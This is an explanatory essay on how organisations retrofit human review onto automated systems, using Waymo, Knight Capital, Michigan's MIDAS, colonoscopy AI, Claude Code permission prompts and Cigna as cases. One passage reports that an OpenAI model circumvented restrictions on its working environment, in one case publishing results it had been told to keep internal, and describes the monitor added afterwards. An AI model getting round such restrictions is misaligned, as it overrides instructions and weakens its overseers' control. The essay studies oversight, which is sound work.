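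As a rough calculation, suppose all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation and each took an agent one minute. That is about 117 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in less than two hours, yet the blackout lasted all day. So either the requests came in a very sharp peak, they took much longer than a minute, far fewer than 70 agents were free because they also served other cities, or the company handled the queue badly. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith offers this last explanation as speculation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning such requests elsewhere in the industry, and thinks they can make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for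 its own answer.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. This seems right on the evidence Waymo has released. The confirmation check worked as intended each time a car used it. Waymo said it introduced the check "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", when the fleet was small. The check was an early safeguard rather than a retrofit, and Waymo kept it as the fleet grew to more than 2,500 cars. A larger fleet sends more requests even if each car sends them no more often than before.

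The blackout also violated the queue model's assumption that requests are independent. On a normal day, requests are spread out because cars run into unrelated problems, such as a broken signal in one place and confusing roadworks in another. A power cut makes hundreds of cars request help with the same problem within the same hour. Staffing for the average load, or even for a busy ordinary day, gives no protection against such a surge.

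Waymo's main remedy was to reduce requests from its cars at dark signals by marking a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. An internal alert also goes off when such requests suddenly increase, so that staff can respond earlier. At a hearing before a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, the company apologised for the poor communication and said that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. But KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that its representative could not say how many people it had added. Another Waymo manager told the supervisors that the company can increase remote assistance as demand rises, though it evidently did not do so fast enough in December.

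Whether it is safe to ask less often depends on what the agents had been catching. If they approved nearly every request at a dark signal, the check mostly added delay. But if they stopped one car in a hundred from making a dangerous crossing, the new software has to recognise those cases itself. In explaining the blackout, Waymo did not say how often its agents refused requests. Agents can also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent.

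Experts disagreed about whether the episode showed a need for more human involvement or less. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars need less human involvement. He argued in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* that they could have pulled over by themselves and that regulators had caused the trouble by requiring a mobile connection. (That report attributes the trouble to a mobile network failure, whereas Waymo's filing attributes it to the number of requests.) The two positions are less opposed than they look,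 because a car that can get out of traffic before it waits needs an answer much less urgently, so the same number of agents can handle more cars.

A 2024 California law requires companies to run a phone line on which first responders reach a human within 30 seconds, but only from July 2026, after the blackout. It sets no such limit for the queue of requests from the cars themselves. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* describes robotaxis stalling again on 4 July in the crowds around the city's fireworks, with some removals taking three to four hours. The reports mention blocked streets and empty batteries but no backlog of requests, so they don't show whether Waymo's changes would hold in another blackout.

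### Decisions too fast for anyone to approve

For some systems, no realistic number of reviewers would be enough. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital switched on faulty trading software. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the software sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. If a reviewer needed just five seconds per order, Knight would have needed some 7,400 reviewers working at once to keep up with roughly 1,500 orders a second. By the time they answered, the prices they were looking at would have changed.

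Regulators had already accepted that a person cannot approve such orders one by one. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, known as Rule 15c3-5. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any check on the way. The rule makes the broker responsible for automatic controls that act before an order reaches the exchange. These must be reasonably designed to do the following:

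- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders whose price or size falls outside set bounds
- reject orders that look like duplicates

Each test needs only the order and a few stored numbers, so a computer can apply it in a fraction of a second. People set the limits, receive immediate reports of completed trades, and review the controls regularly. The broker's chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. A broker with 200 customers has 200 sets of limits to consider, even if those customers send millions of orders, so staff can spend much longer than five seconds on each set.

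The rule was in force when Knight's software failed. In its 2013 order against the firm, the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before its orders left for the market. Before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A working limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the orders automatically.

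Limits on single orders do not help when many firms' reasonable orders add up to a crash. American exchanges deal with this by halting trading. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of normal trading. Separate price bands can trigger a five-minute pause in trading of a single share. During a halt, everything can wait while people work out what is happening, which is not true for a car in a tunnel.

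Even a pause too short for anyone to approve anything may help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. The pause gave buyers a moment to come back, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed, though it might have done so anyway.

Automatic limits stop only what somebody thought to describe. The payment agent's owner could copy the trading rule and have the payment program reject duplicates, any invoice above €10,000, and any payment that takes the day's total past a ceiling. These tests would limit the damage from an agent that went out of control overnight, but a €4,200 payment to a fraudster's account would pass all three.

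## Why do organisations find it hard to put people back into an automated process?

A clerk might have caught the €4,200 payment to a fraudster by phoning the supplier. Before buying the agent, the company employed clerks who did this. Suppose there were six of them, and each invoice took six minutes to check, enter and pay. The agent saved the company six salaries, but it now needs five reviewers to check every payment carefully, so it has to pay five salaries as well as paying for the agent.

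To a finance director, hiring people to check payments will look like cancelling the automation project. She has a point, because if every payment needs a careful check by a person, most of the saving came from leaving out necessary work.

### When errors bring in money

Michigan's unemployment agency also automated when money was short. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and that in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

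The agency switched on its fraud software, MIDAS, in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies in what people had reported about earnings and hours, and it issued findings of fraud on that basis. Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, writes that the state laid off many of its staff in favour of computerised processes. (She is a law professor who represented some of the people whom MIDAS accused.)

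The findings also brought in money. The state demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, with interest. One of Kohl's clients had received $8,946 and was billed more than $50,000. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the fund that held penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, when the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Some of that money came from people who had committed fraud, and none of this proves that officials kept MIDAS running for the income. But a review step would have reduced the state's income from penalties and added salaries, so nobody had a budgetary reason to ask for one.

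Rehiring the old staff would not have been enough either, because automation had multiplied the work as well as removing the reviewers. By Kohl's account, MIDAS decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had processed in either of the two preceding decades.

### Whether the skill is still there

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the software issue findings and had trained staff make the decisions instead. An organisation that has dismissed its experienced people can't do this quickly, because it has to train newcomers for a job that nobody there does any more. Keeping some of them on as supervisors would have been better, provided they stayed good at the work. Bainbridge expected them to get worse at it, because skills fade without use. The most direct recent evidence of this comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

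During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer, such as adenomas. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Four centres in Poland introduced such software in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues later compared colonoscopies that doctors there performed without it in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

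Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The two groups of patients differed, and the researchers adjusted for several differences but may have missed others. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have missed more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

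A Norwegian trial has since suggested the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of the software. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
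|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The difference between the first and last phases was not statistically significant in either group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline that sets in during use might therefore wear off afterwards. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year Japanese study at a single centre, also found no decline in unaided detection, though doctors may improve for other reasons over that long a period.

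The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks in the table. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%.

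All these doctors still steered the camera and watched the screen themselves. A clerk whose company has given the whole job to an agent gets no such practice, so the studies probably understate how much skill she would lose. The doctors were also still in their jobs and could regain their skills. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on precision medicine, describes a related worry that trainees lose the chance to repeat a task and have someone correct them. If a company stops training clerks, it will eventually have no one with a skill to regain.

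### What other departments have built on the agent's speed

Suppose the company finds its reviewers. In the year since it bought the agent, the purchasing department has negotiated a 2% discount from suppliers for paying within 24 hours. If a reviewer holds a €4,200 invoice over the weekend, the company loses €84, which may well be more than the check itself costs. The treasurer has also stopped keeping spare cash in the account, because he knows each morning what will leave it by evening. Both arrangements depend on there being no reviewer, which neither the department nor the treasurer had realised, and both will complain when she starts work.

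In Michigan, according to Kohl, a claimant found to have committed fraud had 30 days to appeal before the decision became final, even if the notice had gone to an old address. The automatic findings stopped in August 2015, but the deductions from wages and tax refunds continued. In January 2017, a federal judge approved an agreement to stop collecting on the old findings. Associated Press' *State apologizes for fraud fiasco, wants to reduce penalties* (2017) reports that the state could resume collection only after staff had reviewed a case individually, upheld the finding and sent the claimant a new notice. Putting a person into the decision therefore meant restarting the process for everyone with an existing automatic finding.

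### Who is allowed to refuse

A clerk who paid invoices by hand could refuse one by leaving it in her tray. The new reviewer has to stop a payment that would otherwise go through, and someone will want to know why. Her job description includes reviewing payments, but it may not specify whether she can still hold one when the purchasing manager tells her that the supplier is threatening to halt deliveries. She probably can't change the agent's matching rules either, because the IT department owns them, so the same mistake can recur every day even if she refuses it each time.

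The Michigan cases that involved staff suggest how much this matters. MIDAS decided many cases alone, but in thousands of others staff became involved after it flagged a claimant. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the cases involving staff and overturned 6,872 fraud findings, or 47.5%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) also attributes 72% of the reversals to findings based on wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter.

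Averaging earnings over a quarter can make an honest claimant look dishonest. In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. That averages $500 a week, so she appears to have been working during the eight weeks when she told the agency she earned nothing.

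An employee who applies the same averaging to the same report will reach the same conclusion as the computer, however careful she is. She can reach a different one only if she has the employer's weekly records, which the agency said were often hard to get, or the authority to reject a finding based on an average. The agency did not say whether its staff had that authority. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging.

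In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished re-examining 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. MIDAS had decided 40,195 of these from the available information alone, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The other 22,589 had gone from the software to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. These final figures come from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The well-known figure of 93% describes an earlier batch of computer-only cases, in which 20,965 of 22,427 findings were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Kohl and others have applied 93% to all of the system's findings, which is too high. If the early batch forms part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only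 findings.

The investigators may not be the reason the error rate was 44% rather than 85%, because the agency did not publish how cases came to be referred, and those that reached an investigator may have been different to begin with. An experiment that sent cases to investigators at random could have shown whether they reduced errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the group with the 44% error rate as involving contact with the claimant as well as staff. Claimants who answer the agency can supply missing facts, so some of the gap may come from their answers rather than from the investigators' judgement. Both figures also leave out 4,955 cases that ended in an appeal.

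A reversal means that the accusation of fraud did not stand up, but the claimant may still have had to repay the benefits. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. In others, it had no weekly wage records to support the charge.

Investigators were involved in 22,589 accusations, and about 9,900 of these (44%) still failed. Even without a fair comparison, that shows staff involvement, as Michigan practised it, was a poor safeguard.

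Michigan has tried to settle the question of authority by law. A bill introduced in October 2015, two months after the automatic findings stopped, took effect in April 2017. Under the *Michigan Employment Security Act*, the agency may not find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent must "examine the facts and independently determine" that someone broke the rules on purpose. The word "independently" gives that employee the right, at least on paper, to disagree with the software, but not the time or wage records to check its findings.

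The supplier of MIDAS had seen no reason to intervene. According to Kohl, the supplier's position was that the system was working as the state intended, and that people asked about turning it off only after newspapers had made it a big enough issue. A supplier can reasonably say that the decision belongs to its customer. But if the customer has laid off the people who would have noticed the errors, each side can assume that the other is checking for them.

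### Judging reviewers by their output

Once the reviewer can refuse payments, her manager needs a way to judge her work, and the easiest thing to count is the number of payments she finishes. With the figures used so far, a reviewer who checks 96 payments a day carefully will see about one error a day and catch four out of five, so on nearly half of her working days she will catch none. A colleague who approves 480 in the same time looks five times as productive. The errors he lets through are found months later in an audit, and the losses probably come out of another department's budget.

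Her manager could reward refusals instead, but that would give reviewers a reason to refuse good payments. To tell good refusals from bad ones, he would need to know which payments were wrong, and then he would have little need for reviewers. Planting known errors among the real cases is one way round this, as a later section describes. Without it, he can see only the queue, so he manages that. If Osmani's explanation of the Polish study is right, a fuller schedule caused the missed adenomas, which means pressure to get through more cases also affects highly trained people with plenty of authority.

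### Does the system have to stop first?

In 2026 OpenAI had to add supervision to a model that its own staff were already using. Its July post, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, describes a model designed to work alone on a problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got round restrictions on its working environment, in one case to publish results it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI explains that many safety controls judge one action at a time, and that a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

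OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to keep to its instructions over longer runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that there had been no serious circumvention since. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't include rates.

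OpenAI avoided most of the obstacles Michigan faced. The people who had built the model still worked there, no outside customers were waiting for its output, and the company could switch it off without asking anybody. It also needed few reviewers, since the monitor alerts a person only when something looks wrong. Users still want fewer interruptions, though. OpenAI says it made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less, without weakening it.

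Both organisations stopped the automated system before they changed who was in charge. Two cases that became public because something had gone wrong can't show that every retrofit has to begin this way, but there are good reasons for it. MIDAS had produced roughly 2,800 unappealed fraud findings a month. If it had continued, staff would have had to examine new cases at that rate while working through the old ones, which alone kept them busy until August 2017. A halt also removes the temptation to check each case less thoroughly to keep up with the system.

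But a halt can also hurt the people the system serves. If Michigan had switched off everything, unemployed people would have waited for their benefits. It could instead stop the automatic accusations and leave payments running. The invoice company could hold every payment to a new bank account, where fraud is most likely, and let the agent keep paying known accounts. The case for a halt is strongest when errors do lasting harm and nobody knows how common they are, and weak when mistakes are easy to reverse and trained reviewers are ready to start soon. A halt must also cover the continuing effects of earlier decisions, which in Michigan meant the deductions from people's wages.

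### Who takes the blame

Suppose a company adds human review to an automated payment system, so that every payment carries a reviewer's name. A reviewer who has one minute per payment approves €4,200 that goes to a fraudster. The log records her approval, but not the manager who set the one-minute limit or the programmer who left the supplier's previous bank details off her screen.

She has become what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. A retrofit is especially likely to produce one because the reviewer arrives after other people have set the speed, the rules and the information she gets. Her approval is then the only human act in the record. A company may even find a reviewer who catches nothing worth her salary if she takes blame that would otherwise fall on its managers, and it would then have no reason to give her more time.

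A named examiner is arguably worth having even if she catches few errors. In Michigan's automatic cases, nobody had to give reasons. Carr reports that when people challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them. About 3,000 people then waited until January 2024 for a $20 million settlement. If an examiner has to sign each finding and record what she looked at, the claimant has somebody to question and a judge can see whether there was any evidence. An examiner who knows she will have to answer for her decisions may also protest when her workload makes it impossible to decide properly, but she may equally keep quiet.

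The reply is right about the duty to give reasons, but it doesn't settle who should be named as responsible for each decision. It is fair to hold the reviewer responsible for the payments she had time to examine. Whoever chose to allow one minute per payment is responsible for that choice, and the company could record that person's name in the log next to the reviewer's.

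## How does approval turn into rubber-stamping?

The reviewer who approved the €4,200 payment had one minute to review it. Long queues explain much careless approval, and the company can fix that by hiring more reviewers. But reviewers with plenty of time also stop checking, for reasons that extra staff won't remove. They get used to the prompt, stop expecting errors, trust the machine over the evidence, or see its answer before forming their own. They may also have concluded, correctly, that careful reading isn't worth the effort.

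A high approval rate doesn't show that any of this has happened. A team that carefully checks all 480 of the payment agent's daily invoices refuses about four of the five bad ones and approves the other 476, or 99%. Someone who approves everything without looking reaches 100%. Telling them apart requires knowing what each does with a bad invoice.

### Getting used to the prompt

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. People who move next to a railway line soon stop noticing the trains. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents keep approving the prompts that let the agent continue but no longer pay close attention to them. They add that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. Users need to make that switch when an agent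 unexpectedly asks to do something dangerous.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands on a programmer's computer and can ask for permission before each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though most of the commands are probably harmless and should be approved.

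The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who let any command run, and another 43% whose rules have nearly the same effect because they allow any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

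Users do refuse other things, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. That suggests they can still say no when the question seems worth reading, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. A programmer may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, without considering whether it's dangerous.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to find out what people do with a request they ought to refuse. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it.

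Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its *machine reviewer*, a separate program that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. (Anthropic calls it "auto mode".) It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
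|---|---|---|---|
| Machine blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Machine allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The person alone catches 143, the machine alone catches 937, and the two together catch 943. Adding the person to the machine therefore raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The gain is smaller than the testers' overall record would suggest. If they had done as well on the 116 commands that the machine allowed, they would have refused about 16, but they refused only six. Presumably the testers and the machine both tended to catch the commands that looked more alarming. Six is a small number, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second reviewer catches a fixed share of what the first one misses.

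Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The machine's rate did not change. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could tiredness or a wish to finish a paid job. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If people who clicked fast got through more prompts than people who read them, the later figure partly reflects a change in who was being tested.

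Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. It reports no false-alarm rate for the machine or the testers, and a machine that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving. Programmers protecting their own work might well do better than 13.6%. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

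Some evidence from real work points the same way. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the machine reviewer. But users had picked the mode themselves, perhaps to suit different kinds of work, and another model did the grading. The finding about people seems safer than the comparison. Even if the true refusal rate on real projects were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would still go through. (Whether a machine reviewer should replace the person is a question for the section on designs.)

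### Missing what is rare

Even a reviewer who isn't tired has trouble catching rare errors. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people report whether a picture contains a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss about 10% of targets when half the pictures contain one, but 30% to 40% when targets are rare, a difference called the *low-prevalence effect*.

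Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes in the searcher. They relied on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell targets from everything else (*sensitivity*) from how much evidence that person wants before reporting one (the *criterion*). Let H be the share of real targets that a person reports, and F the share of target-free pictures in which she wrongly reports one. Then

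sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The higher the criterion, the readier she is to answer that nothing is there.

When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. People who miss rare targets can therefore distinguish them as well as before but are less willing to report them.

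This shift can be reasonable because it reduces the total number of mistakes. Suppose a reviewer practises on a pile of invoices, half of them bad. She misses 10% of the bad ones and wrongly refuses 10% of the good ones, which gives her a sensitivity of 2.56. If she then reviews 1,000 real invoices, ten of them bad, and keeps the same criterion, she will miss one bad invoice and refuse 99 good ones. If she raises her criterion until she misses 35% of the bad ones, the same sensitivity means she wrongly refuses only about 1.5% of the good ones. She then misses three or four bad invoices and refuses about 15 good ones, which reduces her mistakes from 100 to about 18.

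A manager who only counts mistakes would prefer her new criterion. Her old one is better only if missing a bad invoice does more harm than about 34 needless refusals. Missing a fraud clearly does, since 34 phone calls to suppliers cost far less than €4,200. But a reviewer who hears complaints about held payments every day, and about fraud once a year, will not naturally give fraud that much weight.

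Researchers do not agree that the criterion is the main problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and tracked when their attention drifted. They blame most of the misses on drifting attention, as their title indicates. The remedy depends on the cause, because shorter shifts should help a reviewer whose mind wanders but do little for an alert one who wants more evidence than an invoice can give her.

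Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers were worse at noticing road hazards when hazards became rare. Other remedies have also done badly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including putting two people on the same search and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one attempt raised detection, by mixing in short bursts with many targets and telling people how they had done, and it also produced more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite a different study in which a forced delay did help. A finance director who adds a second approver should not expect that person to make up for what the first one misses.

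Immediate feedback on each picture makes the shift larger, according to Caruso and colleagues. Almost all of the feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, the shift is weaker, and it can even reverse in tasks where people classify one item at a time. In that case, as bad cases become rare, people start to count milder ones as bad.

Approving an invoice has something in common with both kinds of task, so we can't assume that the miss rates from visual search apply to paperwork. The usual feedback in an office is also misleading, because nothing bad appears to happen after most approvals. For several months, a reviewer sees no more sign of trouble from a fraudulent invoice than from a good one, so both approvals seem correct. If she learns from this as people learn from feedback in the laboratory, she will become more willing to approve invoices,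 partly because of approvals that were mistakes.

The figure of 1.8 is probably too high. The smaller studies in the analysis reported larger shifts, which may mean that small studies with weak results never got published. About 140 results met the inclusion criteria, but fewer than half had enough data to use.

### Trusting the machine over the evidence

A person reviewing an agent's work gets a suggested answer with every case, unlike participants in most visual search experiments. This introduces *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers measure it by planting wrong suggestions among the right ones.

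*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Although they were free to ignore the advice, those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others.

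Part of the 12-point gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice, because the comparison group's advice had no planted errors and may have raised its score. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that knowing about automation bias is not enough protection, because these doctors had just finished a course on it. The planted errors appeared in half the cases, so a doctor who noticed them had good reason to grow suspicious, unlike a reviewer who sees one bad invoice in a hundred.

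Experience only partly protected radiologists from following wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, and the researchers had made some of these suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists did about equally well, with 80% and 82% correct. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists fell to 20% and the very experienced ones to 46%.

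These radiologists had the image in front of them, but reviewers of agents often rely on weaker evidence. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to describe accurately what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed the automated tests. Other users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. People keep using these shortcuts because each works most of the time. For the invoice reviewer, the equivalent is trusting a green tick beside the words "matches purchase order".

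### Seeing the proposal first

An approval screen shows the reviewer a proposal before she has formed an opinion, which leads to some *anchoring*. This is the tendency of a judgement to stay close to the first number or answer a person sees. Unlike automation bias, anchoring depends on the order in which things appear, not on their source, so it would occur even if a trusted colleague had made the proposals.

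*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested the effect of when people see an AI tool's findings. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with the tool's help. Some saw its findings immediately, while others first had to record provisional findings of their own. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the tool less often, and they took no longer despite the extra step.

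Having reviewers answer first can have a drawback. These radiologists were less likely to agree with the tool whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have anchored on their own first answer instead of the tool's. Answering first made them more independent of the tool, which is useful only if their own judgement is good.

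With an ordinary approve button, the agent's proposal is always the anchor. The agent proposes to pay an account ending in 7731, and the reviewer looks for reasons why that might be right. She will probably find some, since the name, the amount and the purchase order all fit. If someone had asked her which account the printing firm uses, she would have had to open the firm's file, where she might have found a different number.

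### What careful reading is worth to the reviewer

All of this treats the reviewer as somebody who wants to catch errors and fails. She may also have no good reason to try. Let p be the share of payments that are wrong, c the chance that a careful reading catches an error, and B what it costs her personally to pass one, counted in minutes of her own time. A careful reading that takes t minutes pays off for her only if

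p × c × B > t

The left side is the loss she can expect to avoid by reading one payment. It depends on the chance that the payment contains an error (p), the chance that she catches the error if there is one (c), and the loss to her if she approves it (B).

With the payment agent's figures (p = 1%, c = 80% and t = five minutes), B must exceed 5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = 625 minutes, or more than ten hours. Improving a system weakens the motive to check it. If only 0.1% of the agent's payments were wrong, B would have to exceed 6,250 minutes, or 13 working days.

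B is rarely that large in office jobs. Suppose a bad payment leads to an awkward half-hour with the finance director. Then p × c × B is 0.24 minutes, so a check is worth about 14 seconds of her time, if a check that short could catch as much. If the company traces only half of the errors back to her, B falls to 15 minutes and the check is worth only about seven seconds.

The company's incentives differ from the reviewer's. Suppose a bad payment costs the company €4,200 and five minutes of a reviewer's time costs €2.50. At an error rate of 1%, a careful check saves the company an expected €33.60. At 0.1%, it saves €3.36, still more than the €2.50 it costs. Throughout this range, the company gains from careful reading but the reviewer loses by it, so a manager who calls her lazy is overlooking the incentives he set. Careful checks stop being worthwhile for the company only when fewer than about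 one payment in 1,300 is wrong.

The effects described earlier raise this threshold. If she is less likely to catch errors because they are rare, and her chance of catching one falls from 80% to 60%, the threshold at an error rate of 0.1% rises from 6,250 minutes to 8,333. She also acts on her estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. A reviewer who has stopped reading finds no errors, concludes that the agent makes hardly any, and feels justified in not reading.

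People don't weigh their choices as strictly as the formula implies. Many reviewers take pride in their work or dislike the thought of harming somebody, and B should include those motives as well as consequences like an unpleasant meeting. A nurse who checks a drug dose may have a B of thousands of minutes even if no one threatens her. The formula is most convincing for dull, repetitive approvals in which the reviewer never meets the person affected.

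Rewards can help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Heavier punishment for missed errors can lead a frightened reviewer to protect herself by refusing anything unusual.

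### Cigna's doctors

Reviewers at the American health insurer Cigna were highly qualified but, by most accounts, barely looked at the claims they signed. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor bills Cigna for a test, software compares the test with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list for that test, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, whose signature approves the refusal to pay.

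Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

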